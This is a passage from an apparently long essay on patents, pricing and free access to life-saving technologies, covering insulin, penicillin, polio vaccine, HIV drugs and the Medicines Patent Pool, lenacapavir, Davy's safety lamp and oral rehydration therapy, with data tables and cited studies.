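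Olsen and colleagues report that roughly one in six American insulin users ration it because of cost, which can cause life-threatening complications. Joshua Pearce attributed more than 94,000 American deaths a year to insulin patents by comparing diabetics' death rates in the United States and Canada. Acri (2026), in *Quantifying the Human Mortality Costs of Patent-Based Intellectual Property*, objects that Pearce did not account for Canada's universal health care or its much lower obesity rate. Pearce also did not show that the people who died had gone without insulin. These objections make the figure too unreliable to use. But Acri's suggestion that a full analysis would probably show patents saving diabetics' lives overall is also untested.

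Since 2023, limits on what patients pay at the pharmacy have given Americans some relief, and all three companies have cut the list prices of several older insulins by about 70 percent. KFF's *Out-of-Pocket Costs for Insulin Among People with Medicare Decreased by Half* (2026) reports that the average payment per prescription fell from $54 in 2020 to $25 in 2024 for people in Medicare, the public programme for older and disabled Americans, who receive no low-income subsidy. Twenty-nine states and Washington, DC, cap payments under private insurance, according to KFF's *Exploring Insulin Cost-Sharing Caps for Patients with Private Coverage* (2026). These caps leave the insurer to pay the rest and do not help people without insurance. In one poll, nearly 40 percent of insulin users paid more than $150 a month (American Diabetes Association, *Nearly 40 Percent of Insulin Users Polled Pay More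 Than $150*, 2026).

California now sells insulin under its own label. Five pens cost $55, compared with $89 to $411 for leading brands, according to *Newsom Promotes Affordable Insulin* (Hart, 2026). The state distributed more than 120,000 packs in seven months, but uptake has been limited. A San Francisco pharmacist who stocked the pens had not yet dispensed any.

In poorer countries patents are a smaller part of the problem, since human insulin has none. Beran and colleagues put the average public-sector price at $35.40 for a year's supply, but public clinics often have no insulin, and patients must then buy it privately for much more. The researchers cite an estimate that up to 60 percent of insulin users worldwide lack secure access to affordable supplies. *Estimated Sustainable Cost-Based Prices for Diabetes Medicines* (2024) reports that the three large companies hold 83 percent of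 the market in low- and middle-income countries and that there are only about ten independent makers worldwide. A new maker has to pay for a factory and regulatory approval, then compete for customers who can pay very little.

### Penicillin and the American patents

Alexander Fleming described penicillin, a bacteria-killing substance made by a mould, in 1929. Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and their Oxford colleagues turned it into a medicine and published their results and methods in 1940 and 1941. According to *The Discovery of Penicillin*, Chain thought a patent essential, while Florey and others considered it unethical to patent a life-saving drug. Henry Dale was among the senior scientists who advised against a patent. British practice allowed a patent on a process for making a chemical but not on the chemical itself, so Oxford could at most have protected its own production method.

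That method produced very little penicillin. In February 1941 the Oxford team's first patient, a policeman with a severe infection, improved for several days and then died after the supply ran out. Florey took the method to the United States that summer. Researchers there found a higher-yielding mould and fed it corn steep liquor, a by-product of corn processing. Companies learned to grow the mould throughout deep tanks instead of on the surface of shallow dishes.

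Two American wartime agencies coordinated the work. *Alexander Fleming*, a biographical article, describes an unprecedented exchange of technical information among more than twenty companies, universities and government. The Allies also restricted publication about production, so only those inside the programme learned from this exchange. The secrecy was incomplete. *What's in a Name?* reports that German officials asked the Pasteur Institute in France for Fleming's mould and received a strain that made no penicillin, but that Fleming had already sent cultures to a German scientist in the 1930s.

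American output grew more than three-hundredfold in two years. The last column assumes one million units per patient, though doses varied widely.

| Year | American output, in units | Patients it could treat |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 21 billion | 21,000 |
| 1944 | 1,663 billion | 1.7 million |
| 1945 | More than 6,800 billion | 6.8 million |

In 1943 most penicillin went to the armed forces, and a committee led by the Boston physician Chester Keefer chose which civilians would receive the rest. Hospitals began to receive regular supplies for civilians in 1944, and American pharmacies could sell penicillin from March 1945. British patients could get it on prescription from June 1946. Patents did not cause this rationing, so waiving them would not have ended it sooner.

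The American company Merck and Andrew Moyer, a US government scientist who had worked on corn steep liquor, filed patents on methods of producing penicillin. After the war, British firms paid American companies for deep-tank methods and know-how developed in the United States. Nobody charged them for Fleming's discovery or Oxford's published work, although a popular story holds that Britain gave penicillin away and then had to pay Americans for its own discovery.

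The Dutch company Nederlandsche Gist- en Spiritusfabriek developed penicillin during the war from its own mould and with its own production methods, so it stayed out of the patent disputes. Its sales later helped to lower prices. An Oxford patent on extraction might have given British firms something to trade for American technology, but it would not have covered deep-tank fermentation.

### Salk's vaccine and the Cutter incident

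Polio is a viral infection that can paralyse or kill. On 12 April 1955, the day researchers announced that Salk's vaccine worked, the broadcaster Edward R. Murrow asked Salk who owned the patent. Salk said the people did, and added, "Could you patent the sun?"

Salk may not have been able to patent his polio vaccine, although his answer implies that he chose not to. Jane Smith reported in *Patenting the Sun* (1990) that lawyers for the charity behind the vaccine had looked into a patent and concluded that the vaccine did not qualify because it relied too heavily on known techniques. This does not mean that Salk wanted to profit, but his remark is poor evidence that he gave up a fortune. Sabin's reasons are better documented. He said that people had urged him to patent his own vaccine, which used a weakened live virus, and that he refused. *Albert Bruce Sabin* quotes him calling it "my gift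 to all the world's children".

Salk's work did not depend on future sales, because donors had already paid for it. According to *Vaccines Through Centuries*, Franklin Roosevelt, a polio survivor, founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938, and it later became the March of Dimes. The foundation supported Salk's research and a trial involving more than 1.8 million children. The vaccine gave about 90 percent protection against paralytic polio, according to *Controversies in Selecting Nobel Laureates*. The foundation had ordered about $9 million worth of vaccine before the result was known, so manufacturers could build up production without a patent or a guaranteed public market.

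The government licensed five companies within hours of the announcement. To make the vaccine, they had to grow live poliovirus and kill all of it with formaldehyde. During the trial, the manufacturers, Salk's laboratory and the government had each tested the batches. For public sale, officials relied mainly on the companies' own records. Companies had to submit records only for the batches that passed, so officials could not see how often a company's process had failed.

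One of the five, Cutter Laboratories in California, released batches that contained live virus. In *The Cutter Incident* (2005), the vaccine researcher Paul Offit counts 164 people severely paralysed and 10 dead. Many of them were unvaccinated and had caught the virus from vaccinated children. Cutter withdrew its vaccine on 27 April, and in early May the government suspended the whole programme to inspect the manufacturers.

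A patent could have given Salk or the foundation the power to test each batch, as Toronto did with insulin, but the government did not need one because a law dating from 1902 already required vaccine makers to hold a federal licence. The failure was in how officials used their licensing power. They corrected it by requiring more sensitive tests and better filtration, and by setting up a larger agency to supervise vaccines. Vaccination then resumed, and American polio cases fell from about 29,000 in 1955 to about 5,500 in 1957.

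## Exclusive drug patents, generic competition and shared licences: HIV medicines

Nobody held a patent on Salk's polio vaccine, so five companies could sell it from the day officials licensed it. The medicines that control HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, were patented. Effective treatment arrived in 1996, but for years hardly anyone in Africa received it, and millions of people died. The price of a year's treatment has since fallen by more than 99 percent, and more than 30 million people now take the drugs. Exclusive patents caused part of the delay, but some governments and health systems also failed to get the drugs to patients even when they were cheap or free.

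### How a patent raises the price of a drug

Most of the cost of a new drug is research and trials before the first sale. After that, a year's supply of pills may cost little to make. A patent owner with no competitors charges whatever price earns it the most, and where a few patients are rich and most are poor, that price can be very high.

Suppose 1,000 people need a drug that costs $200 per person a year to make. A hundred of them can pay $10,000 a year, and the other 900 can pay $300. The patent owner makes a yearly profit of $980,000 by selling to 100 people at $10,000, but only $100,000 by selling to all 1,000 at $300. So it charges $10,000, and 900 people go without the drug even though they could pay more than it costs to make.

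A generic is a copy of a drug made by a company other than the original maker. A single generic maker might charge only a little less than the original company. When several compete, each gains by undercutting the others, so the price falls towards $200, which everyone in the example can afford.

The owner could also charge rich and poor buyers different prices. Drug companies do this between countries, but a low price in one country can cost them money in others, because traders may resell the cheap version abroad and other governments may demand the same discount. Charging different prices within a country is harder still. Cockburn and colleagues, who found that long patents sped up drug launches, also found that new drugs arrived sooner in countries with more unequal incomes. They suggest this is because a wealthy minority there could pay for the drugs.

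### TRIPS and the Doha Declaration

India became the main source of cheap HIV drugs because of its patent law. Chaudhuri, Goldberg and Jia explain in *Estimating the Effects of Global Patent Protection in Pharmaceuticals* that from 1972 to 2005 India granted no patents on medicines themselves, only seven-year patents on manufacturing processes. An Indian company that developed its own process for making a drug could sell it at home, and abroad wherever no local patent blocked it. By 2002 India made more generic drugs by volume than any other country.

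The TRIPS Agreement, the WTO's intellectual property treaty, took effect in January 1995 and closed this route in stages. Developing countries had five years to comply, and those that had granted no product patents in a field had five more (Duggan, Garthwaite and Goyal, 2016, *The Market Impacts of Pharmaceutical Product Patents in Developing Countries*). Meanwhile, India had to keep a "mailbox" where companies could deposit patent applications for later examination. By 2005 nearly 95 percent of countries had product patents. The first generation of HIV drugs predated the treaty and could still be copied legally in India, but newer ones could now receive full patents there.

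In November 2001, trade ministers meeting in Qatar adopted the Doha Declaration on TRIPS and public health. It affirmed that the TRIPS treaty should not stop governments from protecting public health, and that each government could decide when to grant a compulsory licence. The treaty already allowed these licences, although The Conversation describes the declaration as allowing them. The declaration mainly gave governments more confidence that they could use them without losing a trade dispute. It also let the least developed countries postpone drug patents until at least 2016, which WTO members later extended to 2033. Governments later argued over whether to waive the treaty's patent rules for Covid-19 vaccines.

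### Cheap generics and the money to buy them

In July 1996, researchers at the international AIDS conference in Vancouver reported that three drugs taken together could suppress HIV for long periods. Deaths from AIDS in rich countries soon fell steeply. The treatment cost $10,000 to $15,000 a year, and patients had to take it for life. Brazil promised free treatment the same year and kept the cost down by having state laboratories make the drugs that had no Brazilian patent. Most poor countries lacked the laboratories and the money to do the same.

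In May 2000 five large drug companies offered discounts to poor countries, to be negotiated with each government separately. In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a three-drug combination for $350 per patient per year to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières and for $600 to governments. Different companies held the patents on the three drugs elsewhere, but none of the drugs was patented in India, so Cipla could also combine them in a single pill, which was easier to take and distribute. Within weeks, several of the original companies cut their prices in Africa.

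Even $350 was many times what most African governments spent on health care per person. The number of people treated rose quickly only after donors began to pay. The Global Fund, which finances programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, began work in 2002. The next year the United States announced PEPFAR, an AIDS programme with a planned budget of $15 billion over five years. PEPFAR at first bought mostly brand-name drugs. In 2004 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, began reviewing generics that patents still kept off the American market, which allowed PEPFAR to buy them for use abroad.

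The World Health Organization (WHO) counted about 400,000 people on HIV treatment in low- and middle-income countries at the end of 2003. By 2011 there were about eight million. By the end of 2024 the worldwide total was 31.6 million, and the Global Fund was paying less than $45 per person a year for a better drug combination than the one Cipla had offered.

Lower prices and donor money each made the other more effective. A billion dollars buys a year of drugs for 100,000 people at $10,000 each, for 2.9 million at $350, and for 22 million at $45. Donors would probably not have promised to treat millions of people at the 1996 price, and most patients could not have afforded even the 2001 price without donors. No one can therefore say what share of the lives saved is due to generics alone.

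### What kept South Africans from treatment

South Africa had more people with HIV than any other country, and until 2001 the main obstacle to treating them was price. Treating half a million people at $10,000 each would have cost $5 billion a year. In 1997 the country passed a law to allow imports of cheaper versions of patented drugs, but 39 drug companies and their trade association delayed it with a court challenge, which they dropped in April 2001.

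From then on the government itself was a major obstacle. The maker of nevirapine, a drug that reduces the risk of a mother passing HIV to her baby at birth, had offered in 2000 to donate it. The government confined the drug to a few pilot sites until the Constitutional Court ordered wider use in July 2002. Public clinics began offering long-term treatment to adults only in 2004.

In October 2003 South Africa's Competition Commission concluded that GlaxoSmithKline and Boehringer Ingelheim had charged excessive prices for HIV drugs and wrongly refused to license their patents to generic makers. The companies settled that December by agreeing to license competitors for a royalty of no more than 5 percent.

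Chigwedere and colleagues attribute 86,400 of South Africa's AIDS deaths in 2005 to government policy. They assume that the country could feasibly have treated only half of its patients. The other half corresponds to 160,000 deaths that year, a rough estimate of the deaths caused by other obstacles. Shortages of money, nurses and clinics explain many of them, and many people did not know they were infected.

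If South Africa could have matched neighbouring Botswana's 85 percent, these other obstacles would account for only 48,000 deaths, and policy would account for about 198,000. Botswana was much smaller and had diamond revenue and large private donations, so 85 percent is a generous estimate of what South Africa could have reached. But both countries could buy from the same generic makers by 2005, and the price of the pills explains little of the difference between them.

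### Why companies launch patented drugs sooner

Most medicines lack the donors who bought HIV drugs and the activists who demanded them, and many never go on sale in poor countries. Cockburn and colleagues found that companies had launched 39 percent of the new drugs in their study in ten or fewer countries. It took nine years for a quarter of the possible launches to happen in the average low-income country, compared with two years in high-income countries.

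The researchers explain this with a simple model of a company's decision. Before selling a drug in a new country, a company must get it approved, set up distribution and inform doctors. It launches only if it expects enough profit to recover the cost of doing so. Suppose that cost is $500,000 and 1,000 patients will buy the drug. If the company has a patent with eight years left and makes $100 per patient per year, it earns $800,000 and launches. If competition would cut the yearly profit to $10 per patient, it would earn only $80,000 over eight years, so no company wants to launch first.

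The raw figures fit this model. It took eight years for a quarter of possible launches to happen in countries without drug patents, but less than 2.6 years in countries where patents lasted 17 years or more. Rich countries tend to have longer patents, which exaggerates the contrast, but the relationship held when the researchers left out high-income countries. Strict price controls slowed launches and weakened the effect of long patents by about 40 percent, as expected if companies respond to profit.

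Factors other than exclusive rights can also attract a launch. Launch delays were about 31 percent shorter in countries that had adopted WHO's list of essential drugs, perhaps because the list makes public purchases more likely. A large buyer can have a similar effect. If a donor buys for 100,000 patients in the example above, a profit of $10 per patient brings in $1 million a year, and several generic makers can afford to enter. This is probably why exclusive rights mattered less for getting HIV drugs into Africa than for the average drug in the study.

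### What happened to prices in India

Before India changed its patent law, economists predicted that drug prices would rise sharply. Chaudhuri and colleagues studied fluoroquinolones, a group of antibiotics with American patents that Indian companies were free to copy. They used monthly prices and sales from 1999 and 2000 to estimate how buyers switched between products when prices changed. They then simulated a market without the Indian copies, which they expected patents to remove.

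Without price controls, the foreign companies' prices rose by 100 to 400 percent in the simulation. Even with prices frozen, India lost about $305 million a year, half the value of all sales in the wider class of antibiotics. Much of that loss arose because Indian brands were easier to find in shops than foreign ones. The foreign companies gained less than $20 million. Removing all four groups of Indian products at once caused more than twice the combined loss from removing each group alone, because buyers who lost one Indian drug could no longer switch to another.

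Duggan and colleagues followed about 1,000 drugs on the Indian market from 2003 to 2011. A third of them had received at least one patent by the end of that period. Because the patent office decided applications at unpredictable times, the researchers could compare each patented drug's price before and after its patent with the prices of drugs still waiting for one.

| Drugs compared | Average price rise after a patent |
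|---|---|
| All drugs | About 3% |
| Drugs new to the United States between 1996 and 2004 | About 6% |
| Drugs that only one company sold in India in 2005 | About 20% |

Quantities sold hardly changed. Drugs that received patents had an average of 14.6 sellers in early 2006 and 14.7 in early 2011, so the Indian copies had stayed on the market. The law let companies that were already making a drug continue if they paid a reasonable royalty. The government could also cap prices or grant compulsory licences. It rarely did so, but the threat may have restrained patent owners. Weak enforcement may also have helped.

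The two results are consistent because Chaudhuri and colleagues estimated the cost of patents that remove every copy from the market, while India adopted a system that mostly let existing copies stay on sale. The small price rises are also a poor guide to how patents affect the prices of newer drugs. A company that was already the only seller had no competitors to lose, so even the 20 percent figure leaves out what buyers would have saved if generic makers had later been free to enter.

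The cancer drug Glivec shows how large that saving can be. According to The Conversation, the price of a month's treatment in India fell by 96 percent, from about $2,200 to $88, after the Supreme Court refused the drug's maker, Novartis, a patent in 2013. Glivec is a single and unusually expensive drug.

Kyle and Qian (2014) compared drugs that received patents under TRIPS with drugs that did not, in 59 countries at different income levels. Whether a drug received a patent depended on when its inventor had first applied and when each country complied with TRIPS. According to Cockburn and colleagues' summary, patented drugs cost modestly more, with a smaller difference in poorer countries, and sold in larger quantities. A company with exclusive rights has more reason to promote a drug, since competitors cannot take the extra sales. Kyle and Qian measured prices only where a drug had gone on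 sale, so their price comparison leaves out countries where patients could not buy a drug because no company had launched it.

Patents might therefore bring a drug to a country sooner and make it more expensive once it arrives. The size of each effect depends on the country. In a small market without drug factories, there may be no generic makers to exclude, and companies may be unwilling to sell the drug without exclusive rights. India had dozens of companies able to copy a new drug quickly, and Duggan and colleagues found little evidence that new drugs arrived faster there after 2005.

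### How the Medicines Patent Pool works

Indian companies could legally copy the early HIV drugs, but they needed permission for newer ones. Dolutegravir, which is now part of the standard treatment, is one of these. The Medicines Patent Pool, which Unitaid, a global health agency, has largely financed since 2010, obtains that permission. Galasso and Schankerman describe how it works:

1. The pool draws up a priority list with WHO and other experts, taking into account medical need and where patents are in force.
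2. It asks each patent owner for a licence and negotiates the list of countries, the royalty, and the right to develop children's versions and pills that combine several drugs. The owner may refuse.
3. It invites generic makers to apply for sub-licences, which are never exclusive. Applicants have to show that they can meet quality standards and obtain regulatory approval.
4. The makers develop their versions, get them approved and sell them in whichever of the listed countries they choose. They can often also sell elsewhere if no patent is in force there.

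Most licences require no royalty. When one does, the money usually goes to the patent owner, but in a few cases the pool collects it and passes it to community HIV organisations in the country that paid.

Generic supply takes time to start after a medicine is licensed. Dolutegravir entered the pool in April 2014, and two large generic makers had signed up by July. They did not apply for WHO's quality approval until November 2016 and shipped nothing before the spring of 2017. Manufacturing and regulatory approval delayed supply for those three years, so a broader licence would not have helped.

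A licence can cover up to 131 countries, but it usually leaves out most upper-middle-income ones, such as Brazil and China, which drug companies regard as commercial markets. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. Galasso and Schankerman compared countries with average incomes within $500 of the World Bank's upper-middle-income threshold. Licences covered 56 percent of possible drug-country combinations just below the threshold and 18 percent just above it, although the two groups had similar HIV rates and health spending.

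### What the pool changed for patients

Galasso and Schankerman's finding that the pool increased licences far more than launches comes from 32 countries, mostly middle-income and outside sub-Saharan Africa. The chance of a launch is the chance of a licence multiplied by the chance that a licence leads to a launch:

| | Drug not in the pool | Drug in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one licence | 11% | 84% |
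| Chance that a licence leads to a launch | 62% | 12% |
| **Chance that a licensed maker launches** | **7%** | **10%** |

Pool licences lead to a launch less often because each one covers many countries. Download counts for open-weight AI models could similarly overstate use, because many people who download a model may never use it.

The original companies also sold less once a drug was in the pool. They withdrew quickly and generic makers arrived slowly, so for the first four years a country was about five percentage points less likely to have any seller. After that, the quantity sold was about 61 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, while total spending hardly changed, which implies that the average price fell by about 38 percent. The researchers valued the gain at $27 million for the few drugs and countries with enough data, compared with the $22.9 million it cost to run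 the pool from 2010 to 2015. They consider the $27 million a substantial underestimate because the sales records leave out the region with the most HIV.

Public purchasing records cover that region better. Wang (2019), in *Global Drug Diffusion and Innovation with the Medicines Patent Pool*, combined such records with data on licences in more than 100 low- and middle-income countries from 2000 to 2017. Like Galasso and Schankerman, she compared changes in drugs and countries that came under the pool with changes in those that did not. Adding a drug to the pool for a country raised the generic share of purchases by about seven percentage points, according to UMass Amherst, her university. The effect was larger where the drug had a patent, as expected if the licences caused the increase. It was also larger outside sub-Saharan Africa, where generics started with a smaller share. Wang found no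 sign that companies in the pool did less research as a result.

The pool may have contributed most in small countries outside Africa. Generic makers had often already negotiated their own licences for countries like South Africa and Nigeria, because those countries have so many patients.

### Lenacapavir and the $40 injection

Lenacapavir, from the American company Gilead Sciences, prevents HIV with two injections a year. Pills that prevent HIV have existed since 2012, but many people stop taking them or never start. In 2024 Gilead reported two large trials. In the first, among young women and teenage girls in South Africa and Uganda, none of the 2,134 who received lenacapavir became infected, compared with 16 of the 1,068 who were given an established daily pill. At the pill group's rate, about 32 of those on lenacapavir would have caught HIV. In the second trial, mostly among men who have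 sex with men, two of 2,179 people on lenacapavir became infected, compared with nine of 1,086 on the pill.

Gilead's list price for lenacapavir in the United States is $28,218 a year. In October 2024, eight months before American regulators approved the drug for HIV prevention, Gilead licensed six generic makers to produce it for 120 low- and middle-income countries. It licensed them directly rather than through the Medicines Patent Pool, and it charges no royalty. ABC News' *Generic HIV prevention drug arrives in Zambia* (2026) gives the expected generic price as $40 per person per year, about one seven-hundredth of the American list price.

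Until generics were ready, poor countries depended on Gilead's own supply. The company agreed in 2025 to provide enough lenacapavir for up to two million people over three years without making a profit. Unitaid's *Generic lenacapavir set to expand access to HIV prevention in Zambia* (2026) reports that demand far exceeded what Gilead supplied.

The FDA's approval of the first generic, from the Indian company Dr. Reddy's, became public on 2 November 2026. The approval is "tentative", meaning the product meets American standards but cannot be sold in the United States while Gilead's patent lasts. The first shipment reached Zambia on 25 November, and clinics there expected to start using it within three weeks. The Global Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026) adds that a delivery to Uganda was due within days and one to Zimbabwe in early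 2027. At the end of November 2026, the generic had therefore reached one of the 120 countries and was not yet in use.

Gilead says in its defence that it licensed the drug early so that generic makers could start work before approval, and that it helped them do so. The timing supports this. Unitaid's *U.S. FDA approves first generic injectable lenacapavir for HIV prevention* (2026) reports a gap of 16 months between the original's approval for prevention and the generic's. With dolutegravir, three years passed between the pool's licence and the first shipments. The comparison somewhat favours Gilead, because regulators had already approved lenacapavir in 2022 for treating people with drug-resistant HIV, and a company could have begun copying it then. But nobody knew until 2024 how well it prevented infection.

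Even so, delay leads to more HIV infections. About 2.4 in 100 women like those in the first trial would catch HIV each year without any preventive drug, and about 1.7 in 100 did in the group given the daily pill. If a million such women waited a year for lenacapavir, roughly 24,000 would be infected with no alternative, or 17,000 with the pill. Most would survive but need treatment for life. A wider licence would have prevented these infections only if factories could have supplied the doses.

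The injection releases lenacapavir slowly, so new users also have to take tablets of the drug on the first two days to be protected quickly. On the day the Zambian shipment arrived, Make Medicines Affordable, a group that campaigns against drug monopolies, warned in *Lenacapavir* (2026) that a lack of tablets could undermine the introduction of the generic injection. The licences permit other companies to make the drug, but a clinic that has injections and no tablets still cannot properly start anyone on it.

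Critics more often complain about the countries that Gilead left out. The second trial recruited volunteers in Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Peru, but the 2024 licences cover none of them. All four are upper-middle-income countries or close to it, and drug companies usually keep these markets for themselves. Gilead has said that it will look for other ways to supply such countries. It has a commercial reason to exclude them, since sales there help to recover its research costs, but the people most at risk in Brazil or Peru are often poor. As in the example of the 1,000 patients, a price that suits a country's richer buyers can leave most of the others without the drug.

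A government whose country is excluded from Gilead's licences could still grant a compulsory licence, a right the Doha Declaration confirmed. It would then need a company that knows how to make a sterile, long-acting injection, and the six companies Gilead chose have a two-year head start.

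## When free access was not enough: mining lamps, oral rehydration and Covid-19 vaccines

Gilead chose which companies could copy its HIV injection, but anyone could copy Humphry Davy's safety lamp for miners or mix the salt-and-sugar drink that treats dehydration. In 2020 Moderna promised not to enforce its Covid-19 vaccine patents while the pandemic lasted. The lamp, the drink and Moderna's promise all saved fewer lives than free access seemed to make possible. Mine owners used the lamp to work more dangerous seams, many health workers still do not recommend the drink, and Moderna's promise did not give anyone the knowledge needed to make the vaccine.

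### How Davy's lamp works

Coal seams give off methane, which miners called firedamp, and a candle flame can make it explode. In May 1812 an explosion at Felling colliery, near Gateshead, killed 92 men and boys. A society formed to prevent such accidents turned to Davy, a celebrated chemist, who began work on the problem in October 1815 (James 2015, *Safety Underground*).

By the end of that year Davy had enclosed the flame in a cylinder of fine wire gauze. Air and firedamp pass through the mesh and burn inside it. The metal absorbs enough heat that the gas outside stays too cool to ignite. The flame also changes shape and colour when firedamp is present, which warns the miner. The lamp passed its first underground test in January 1816. It cost five or six shillings, about a day's pay for a collier in full work.

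Davy said he had given the lamp freely for the benefit of humanity. According to James, Davy avoided a patent because George Stephenson, an engineer at Killingworth colliery, had developed a similar lamp at the same time and might have successfully challenged one. Davy still received a reward in 1817, when a group of mine owners presented him with silver plate worth £2,500.

### Did the lamp save lives?

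*Coal Mines Inspection*, a history from 1879, reports that a parliamentary committee in 1835 counted 447 deaths in the 18 years before safety lamps and 538 in the 18 years after. The committee blamed the increase on higher output, larger workings and the opening of seams that gave off more gas.

These totals are weak evidence. The committee admitted that it had failed to get accurate figures, and many counties sent none. The increase was also only 91 deaths, about the number killed at Felling in one day, so one disaster more or less could have reversed the result.

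Deaths per ton of coal offer some evidence that the lamp helped. James reports that deaths per million tons in the north-east rose steeply until 1815, then fell just as steeply and kept declining gradually, except in 1844, when an explosion at Haswell colliery killed 95. This is compatible with the committee's totals, because if the lamp halved deaths per ton and owners then dug twice as much coal, just as many miners would die. But deaths per ton also fall when each miner digs more coal, so they do not show how an individual miner's risk changed.

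The claim that owners moved into more dangerous seams has better support. In 1829 the mining engineer John Buddle told a House of Lords committee that the lamp had made explosions less common in comparable conditions, but that deaths had stayed "nearly about the same" over 34 years (*Evidence of J. Buddle before the Select Committee*). He explained that owners had reopened old collieries and were working mines that would have been impossible to work without the lamp. Before it, the only alternative to a naked flame was a steel mill, a hand-cranked device whose sparks gave little light and could cause an explosion. Buddle knew these mines well, but as a colliery manager he had a reason to blame the deaths on the coal seams rather than on management. A safeguard on an AI model could have a similar effect if it encouraged people to use the model for riskier work.

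The lamp was also less safe than many people believed. The gauze stops a flame reliably only in still air, because a strong enough draught can drive the flame through it. Davy knew this and suggested a shield, but the warning did not reach everyone. The Spectator's *Report of the South Shields Committee on Accidents in Coal-Mines* (1843) quotes a man with long experience of mines who had never heard of the danger until Buddle mentioned it to a parliamentary committee.

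Experiments confirmed the defect, so the evidence for it is much firmer than the death counts. The 1835 committee had every known lamp tested at a London laboratory, and explosions occurred in all but one, a design by Upton and Roberts. Five years later, no mine in the north had adopted that lamp. It went out when a miner carried it at walking pace, and the South Shields investigators feared that irritated workers would do something more dangerous to keep it alight.

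Miners also misused the lamps they had. Some disliked the Davy lamp because it was dimmer than a candle. *Few Words on the Nature and Utility of the Davy Safety Lamp*, instructions for colliers that a Royal Commission printed in 1842, reports from first-hand observation that miners often treated precautions against firedamp with indifference. The South Shields investigators put more of the blame on the owners, who had relied on lamps and neglected ventilation. In one colliery, a single shaft less than 14 feet wide ventilated at least 70 miles of passages.

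Murray and Silvestre, in *Small-scale technologies and European coal mine safety, 1850–1900*, report that 60 percent of British safety lamps in 1868 were still Davy's type. Death rates from explosions fell to almost zero only in the 1890s, after mines had acquired better lamps, mechanical fans and safer explosives. In French and Prussian records, Murray and Silvestre found fewer explosion deaths as the number of fans rose. James Nasmyth had deliberately left one early fan unpatented, which helped it spread in British mines. Free designs helped, but Davy's lamp had to be combined with better ventilation.

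### Salt, sugar and water

Diarrhoea kills by draining the body of water and salts. Plain water does not replace the salts, and for a long time doctors treated severe cases with fluid through a vein, which requires sterile supplies and trained staff. In the 1960s researchers in Dhaka and Calcutta developed a drink of water, salts and glucose. Glucose helps the gut absorb sodium, and water follows. According to *History of development of oral rehydration therapy*, physiologists had seen this effect in animals and had also found that cholera leaves the gut lining intact. The drink replaces the water and salts the patient loses until the infection passes, though it does not stop the diarrhoea.

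At first, experts wanted only doctors and trained health workers to supervise oral rehydration. Fontaine and Newton's *A revolution in the management of diarrhoea* describes how a war overturned that advice. In 1971 about 10 million people fled from what is now Bangladesh into India, and cholera broke out in the camps. Dilip Mahalanabis, a doctor who had helped to develop the oral rehydration solution, was running short of intravenous fluid. He had the solution put in drums, and relatives carried it to the sick in cups.

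*Oral fluid therapy of cholera among Bangladesh refugees* (Mahalanabis, Choudhuri and colleagues, 1973) reported that 3.6 percent of 3,703 patients died. In a special demonstration unit that treated 1,190 of them, the death rate was 1 percent. Fontaine and Newton put the death rate at 20 to 30 percent in camps that used only intravenous fluid. At those rates, about 740 to 1,110 of the 3,703 patients would have died, instead of about 133.

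This was not a controlled trial. Patients in the other camps may have been sicker or arrived later, and the worst cases under Mahalanabis received intravenous fluid first. But differences between patients alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large, and the experience showed that untrained relatives could give the treatment safely. Several medical journals rejected the paper because they did not believe the results.

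### Teaching 12 million households

The World Health Organization set up a programme against diarrhoea in 1978 and promoted ready-made packets of oral rehydration salts (ORS). *Using Oral Rehydration Therapy (ORT) in the Community* (2021) explains why the packets did poorly in rural Bangladesh. Mothers had to read the instructions and measure a litre of water, but fewer than 5 percent of women could read, and the countryside had no standard litre containers. Doctors were sceptical, and shops earned little from the packets because they were so cheap.

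In 1980 BRAC, a Bangladeshi charity, decided to teach every mother in the country to make oral rehydration solution from a three-finger pinch of salt, a fistful of raw sugar and half a litre of water. Its teachers were village women who went from house to house, spending about 20 minutes with each mother. The teachers poured half a litre of water into one of her pots and scratched a line at that level, then she mixed the solution herself.

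BRAC paid the teachers according to what the mothers learned. Monitors later visited a random tenth of the mothers and asked them to make the solution and recall seven points about diarrhoea. A teacher earned four taka for each mother with top marks, less for lower marks and nothing for a mother who could not make the solution. This gave the teachers a reason to improve their lessons, and they made many suggestions for doing so.

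Over ten years the programme reached 12 million households. More than 90 percent of mothers knew how to make the drink, and about 70 percent still reported knowing and using it 15 years after their lesson. But families gave some kind of rehydrating fluid in only about half of all diarrhoea episodes, and in 82 percent of the more severe ones. *Oral rehydration therapy*, a community trial in Bangladesh, reports a much lower figure, about 20 percent of all episodes, probably because it counts only the homemade solution. In the same trial, mothers thought a rice-based version stopped diarrhoea faster but used the sugar version twice as often because it was quicker to make.

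Packets later became easier to get. By 2012 a packet cost $0.06 in Bangladesh and was free in public clinics, according to the University of Washington START Program (2012). *Sustainability of zinc coverage for acute childhood diarrhea in Bangladesh* reports surveys in which 85 percent of young children with diarrhoea received oral rehydration in 2017 and 76 percent in 2022. The drop suggests that even a country with an exceptional record has to keep teaching new parents.

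### Why health workers do not prescribe it

Nearly half of diarrhoea cases worldwide are still not treated with ORS. *Prevalence and Treatment of Diarrhea Among Children in India, 2016-2021* puts coverage in India at about 61 percent, and Our World in Data (2026) reports that fewer than one in five children with diarrhoea receive it in Chad and Cameroon. Child deaths from diarrhoea fell from almost five million a year in 1978, according to Fontaine and Newton, to about 444,000 in 2021. ORS contributed to this fall, as did cleaner water and better nutrition. Treatment with ORS costs a few cents and could prevent most of the remaining deaths.

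*What Drives Poor Quality of Care for Child Diarrhea?* (Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues, 2024) tested three explanations at once on more than 2,000 health care providers in 253 Indian towns. Actors visited the providers, posing as the parent of a two-year-old with diarrhoea. Some asked for ORS, some for antibiotics, and some expressed no preference. Others said they would buy the medicine elsewhere, so the provider could not profit from recommending something more expensive. In half of the towns, the researchers also gave providers a six-week supply of ORS.

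| Change | Effect on the share who prescribed or supplied ORS |
|---|---|
| The parent asks for ORS | Up 27 percentage points, from 28% to 55% |
| The provider has ORS in stock | Up 7 points |
| The provider cannot profit from the sale | No effect on average; up 9 points at pharmacies |

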